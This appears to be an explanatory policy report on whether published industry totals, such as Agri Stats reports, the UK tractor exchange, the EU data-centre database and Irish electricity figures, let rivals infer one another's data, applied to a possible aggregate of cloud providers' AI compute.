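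The judge dismissed the claim against these five processors that exchanging information through Agri Stats was itself unlawful, but sent Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage to trial over an alleged agreement to cut supply. A further order let some buyers take claims against Tyson and one other company to trial, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*.

### An industry total that named nobody

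One Agri Stats report, the weekly Freezer Inventory Report, was much more like the compute total. It gave the combined weight of each cut of chicken in the processors' freezers, without separate figures for any company. In March 2011, after the report had shown six weeks of falling stocks, the chief executive of Mountaire Farms told colleagues to have the sales staff raise prices. Mountaire only needed to know that the industry as a whole had less to sell, not which companies' stocks were falling.

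Output privacy doesn't prevent cloud providers from using a total to set prices, because it only stops readers from learning about individual companies. If providers received frequent totals of their unused AI capacity, each could infer from a sharp fall that customers had few alternatives, even if nobody could estimate any single rival's figure. A total of installed capacity would be less useful for setting prices, since it doesn't show how much is free. The government makes the general point in the Federal Register that averages and anonymised data can still harm competition in some cases.

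Agri Stats stopped reporting on pork and turkey in about late 2019. The government's economic expert estimated that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after allowing for other causes. In another test, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the chicken reports showed was low as to cut one that the reports showed was high. These estimates were never tested at trial. They also measure the combined effect of detailed prices, rankings, plant data and totals, so a compute regulator can't use them to work out how much harm a total would do alone.

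### The proposed settlement

The settlement would let Agri Stats continue, but with much less detailed reports:

- **Content.** Agri Stats must stop its sales reports. With a few exceptions, its other reports may contain only totals, averages and averages for each quartile. They may not name the contributors, rank them or reveal how many there are.
- **Concentration.** If a report covers at least half of US sales in its segment, each total or average must include at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70% of the data.
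- **Age.** Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and production decisions at least 90 days old.
- **Access.** Anyone in the United States may buy most of the reports, at no more than the average price that processors with a single plant pay.

The four cloud providers' total would easily meet the concentration limits, since A has only 38% of it. The regional total that let B estimate A's figure to within 8% would also meet them. The limit for quartile averages is weaker still, because the three plants it requires in each quartile can all have the same owner.

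The settlement is stricter about prices. Express Markets, a subsidiary of Agri Stats, may keep publishing its chicken price reports, which are less detailed and which anyone can buy. But it can normally add a new product category only if at least five processors make the product and none has more than 50% of sales. A total from four cloud providers would not meet the five-company minimum.

Some of the other protections would not carry over well to cloud computing. Hiding the contributors' names and number does little when everyone knows who the large providers are. A 45-day delay would also hide little, since a fleet that grows by 15% a quarter is only about 7% larger after 45 days.

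The rule on access covers who may see the results, which the statistical rules do not. The government objected that processors could see the reports while their customers could not, which gave processors an advantage in negotiations. A secure computation that delivered the total only to the cloud providers would give them the same advantage over the developers who rent from them. Publishing the total would remove that advantage, but would also give outsiders a figure to combine with market estimates. Sending the total only to the regulator would avoid both problems, as long as it stayed secret.

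On 18 May 2026, the court entered an interim order requiring Agri Stats to follow the settlement's terms while the settlement is under review. According to the Justice Department, the judge may enter the final judgment only after a 60-day public comment period and a finding that the judgment is in the public interest. The judge had not yet entered it when the government published the settlement for comment.

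### The British tractor exchange

British tractor makers shared a narrower set of figures, with no prices or costs. For the UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange, a data company used the registration forms for new tractors to produce reports for eight manufacturers and importers, which together had most of the British market. Each member could see how many tractors every other member had sold, by model, local area and short time period.

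The members could track one another from sales figures alone. If a manufacturer cut its prices in one county, the next report would show its sales rising there, and its rivals could respond before it had gained many customers. Manufacturers knew this, so they had less reason to cut prices.

The European Commission ruled against the exchange in 1992. John Deere, one of the members, challenged the decision, but the Court of First Instance upheld it in 1994 and the Court of Justice dismissed a further appeal in 1998. The courts found that in a highly concentrated market, regular and detailed figures on each company's sales remove the uncertainty that makes rivals compete, though they accepted that openness can increase competition when there are many sellers. The Commission did not have to prove that prices had risen, because the likely effect was enough. This result is firmer than the Agri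 Stats settlement because the courts ruled on the exchange itself.

The Commission objected to figures that identified companies, not to industry totals as such, but it recognised that a total for a small area could also identify them. A manufacturer that knew its own sales in a dealer's territory could subtract them from the total, and the Commission treated the result as revealing if fewer than ten tractors had been sold there. A similar limit on chips would not protect cloud providers, because it would depend on the number of chips rather than the number of companies. The invented total includes 13 million H100-equivalents from only four companies, so it would be far above any such limit.

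The nearest equivalent in cloud computing would be a report on each provider's quarterly growth. Regulators probably wouldn't publish one, but B could roughly estimate A's growth from successive totals. The tractor case suggests that competition authorities would care how often the total was published and how closely rivals could use it to track one another, even if no official document named a company.

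### The European Union's data-centre database

The European Union already collects confidential figures from the cloud industry and publishes totals. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report annually on every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Each report gives the site's owner, location, floor area, power demand, energy and water use, and server and storage capacity. The Commission sees all the reports, and each member state sees those for its own territory.

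The Commission publishes figures for each country and for the Union as a whole, including the number of data centres that reported, the number in each size class, and their total power demand, energy use and water use. It also publishes averages for four efficiency measures, such as the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Server capacity, the item closest to compute, is not among the published figures.

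Article 5(5) requires the authorities to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classes this information as commercially sensitive, which gives officials grounds to refuse requests for it under EU transparency laws.

The regulation does less to stop readers from working the figures out. An efficiency average for one type or size of data centre may appear only if it covers at least three data centres. The rule counts sites, not companies, so all three could belong to one operator, and it has no concentration test. It also doesn't apply to the national totals for power, energy and water, which have no stated minimum. If only one data centre in a country reported, the national total would be that site's own figure, and publishing it would seem to conflict with Article 5(5). The regulation does not say how to resolve the conflict.

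Size classes can expose a dominant site even when several others report. Suppose a small country has three reporting data centres with a total power demand of 41 megawatts. The published breakdown lists one very large site (over 10 megawatts) and two small ones (0.5 to 1 megawatt each). The small sites together account for 1 to 2 megawatts, so the very large one accounts for 39 to 40. Any reader can work this out without outside data, and probably also knows which company owns the country's only very large site. The p-percent rule with *p* = 10 would block publication of this total, because the smallest site contributes at most 1 megawatt, which is less than 10 percent of the largest site's demand.

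Suppressing an average for a category with too few sites is somewhat safer. To recover the average by subtraction, a reader would need to know each category's energy use, because the averages are weighted by energy. The regulation provides for a national energy total but not for totals by category. A reader could still estimate the missing weights from the sizes of the sites.

### The dispute over secrecy in the database

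The confidentiality clause became controversial in April 2026. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the Commission had said in its first draft, in December 2023, only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical wording for a new article that would make all information on individual data centres confidential. The final text of March 2024 included their proposal almost word for word. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the data secret.

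Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could break the Union's transparency rules, in particular its duties under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide what is commercially sensitive case by case instead of presuming that everything is. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official said the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text that reflected them. Microsoft said it supported more transparency while protecting confidential business information.

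The case for publishing figures for each site is strongest for energy and water. Residents can't learn from a national total how much water the data centre next to them uses, and researchers can't use it to check the companies' environmental claims. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission worried that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But even with confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centres, or around 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. These figures weaken the argument that confidentiality secures compliance, though they don't show what would happen under a more open system.

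When most sites are missing, a total is a poor guide to the industry's size, and an operator that subtracts its own sites learns only about the others that reported. These gaps protect operators' data by accident, and the protection will shrink as compliance improves. If a company with several large sites starts to report, a reader who knows which company it was can attribute most of the increase in the totals to it.

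Publishing energy and power figures for each site would also change what a compute total reveals. Anyone could add up a provider's sites to estimate its capacity, although some of the power would go to ordinary servers instead of AI chips. A compute total would add little if every provider's figures were public, but if only some were, it would reveal more about the others. The Commission plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, based on a few indicators, but most of what operators report will stay confidential.

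A compute regulator could copy the database's basic design, in which a public authority collects individual reports and publishes totals. The regulator could check each report and would not need a secure computation, but providers would have to trust it with their figures, which secure aggregation is meant to avoid. It would also need a stronger disclosure rule than the database has, one that counted the companies in every total and tested for concentration.

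### Electricity totals in Ireland and the United States

Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes a figure even closer to a single compute total. It reports how much electricity the country's data centres use each quarter, based on the electricity network's meter readings. Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. Several of the largest cloud companies have data centres there.

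Meter readings avoid some of the problems with voluntary or self-reported totals. Operators don't submit the figures, so none can lower the total by lying or expose another operator by filing late. But each operator still knows its own consumption from its bills and can subtract it from the total. Quarterly figures also make the effect of a large new site easier to measure than annual figures would, although most sites fill up gradually and the total combines many operators' growth.

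Electricity use is only a rough guide to AI compute, because the Irish total includes cooling and ordinary servers, and newer chips do more work with the same power. An operator that knew the others' combined electricity use would still be unsure of their compute. The series shows that a government can regularly publish a national total for this industry, and that the public can use it to follow the industry's growth. It doesn't show what Microsoft could learn about Amazon from a total measured directly in chips.

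The United States plans a mandatory survey of data centres' energy use, which the Energy Information Administration would run. The agency usually makes one of two confidentiality promises in its surveys. Under the stronger one, it may use a company's answers only for statistics. Under the weaker one, it keeps trade secrets from the public but may share the answers with other federal agencies. A cloud provider more worried about regulators than rivals would care a great deal which promise applied. Under either promise, the agency would also have to apply suppression rules to limit what rivals could work out from the published totals, and it has waived those rules for some of its energy supply statistics.
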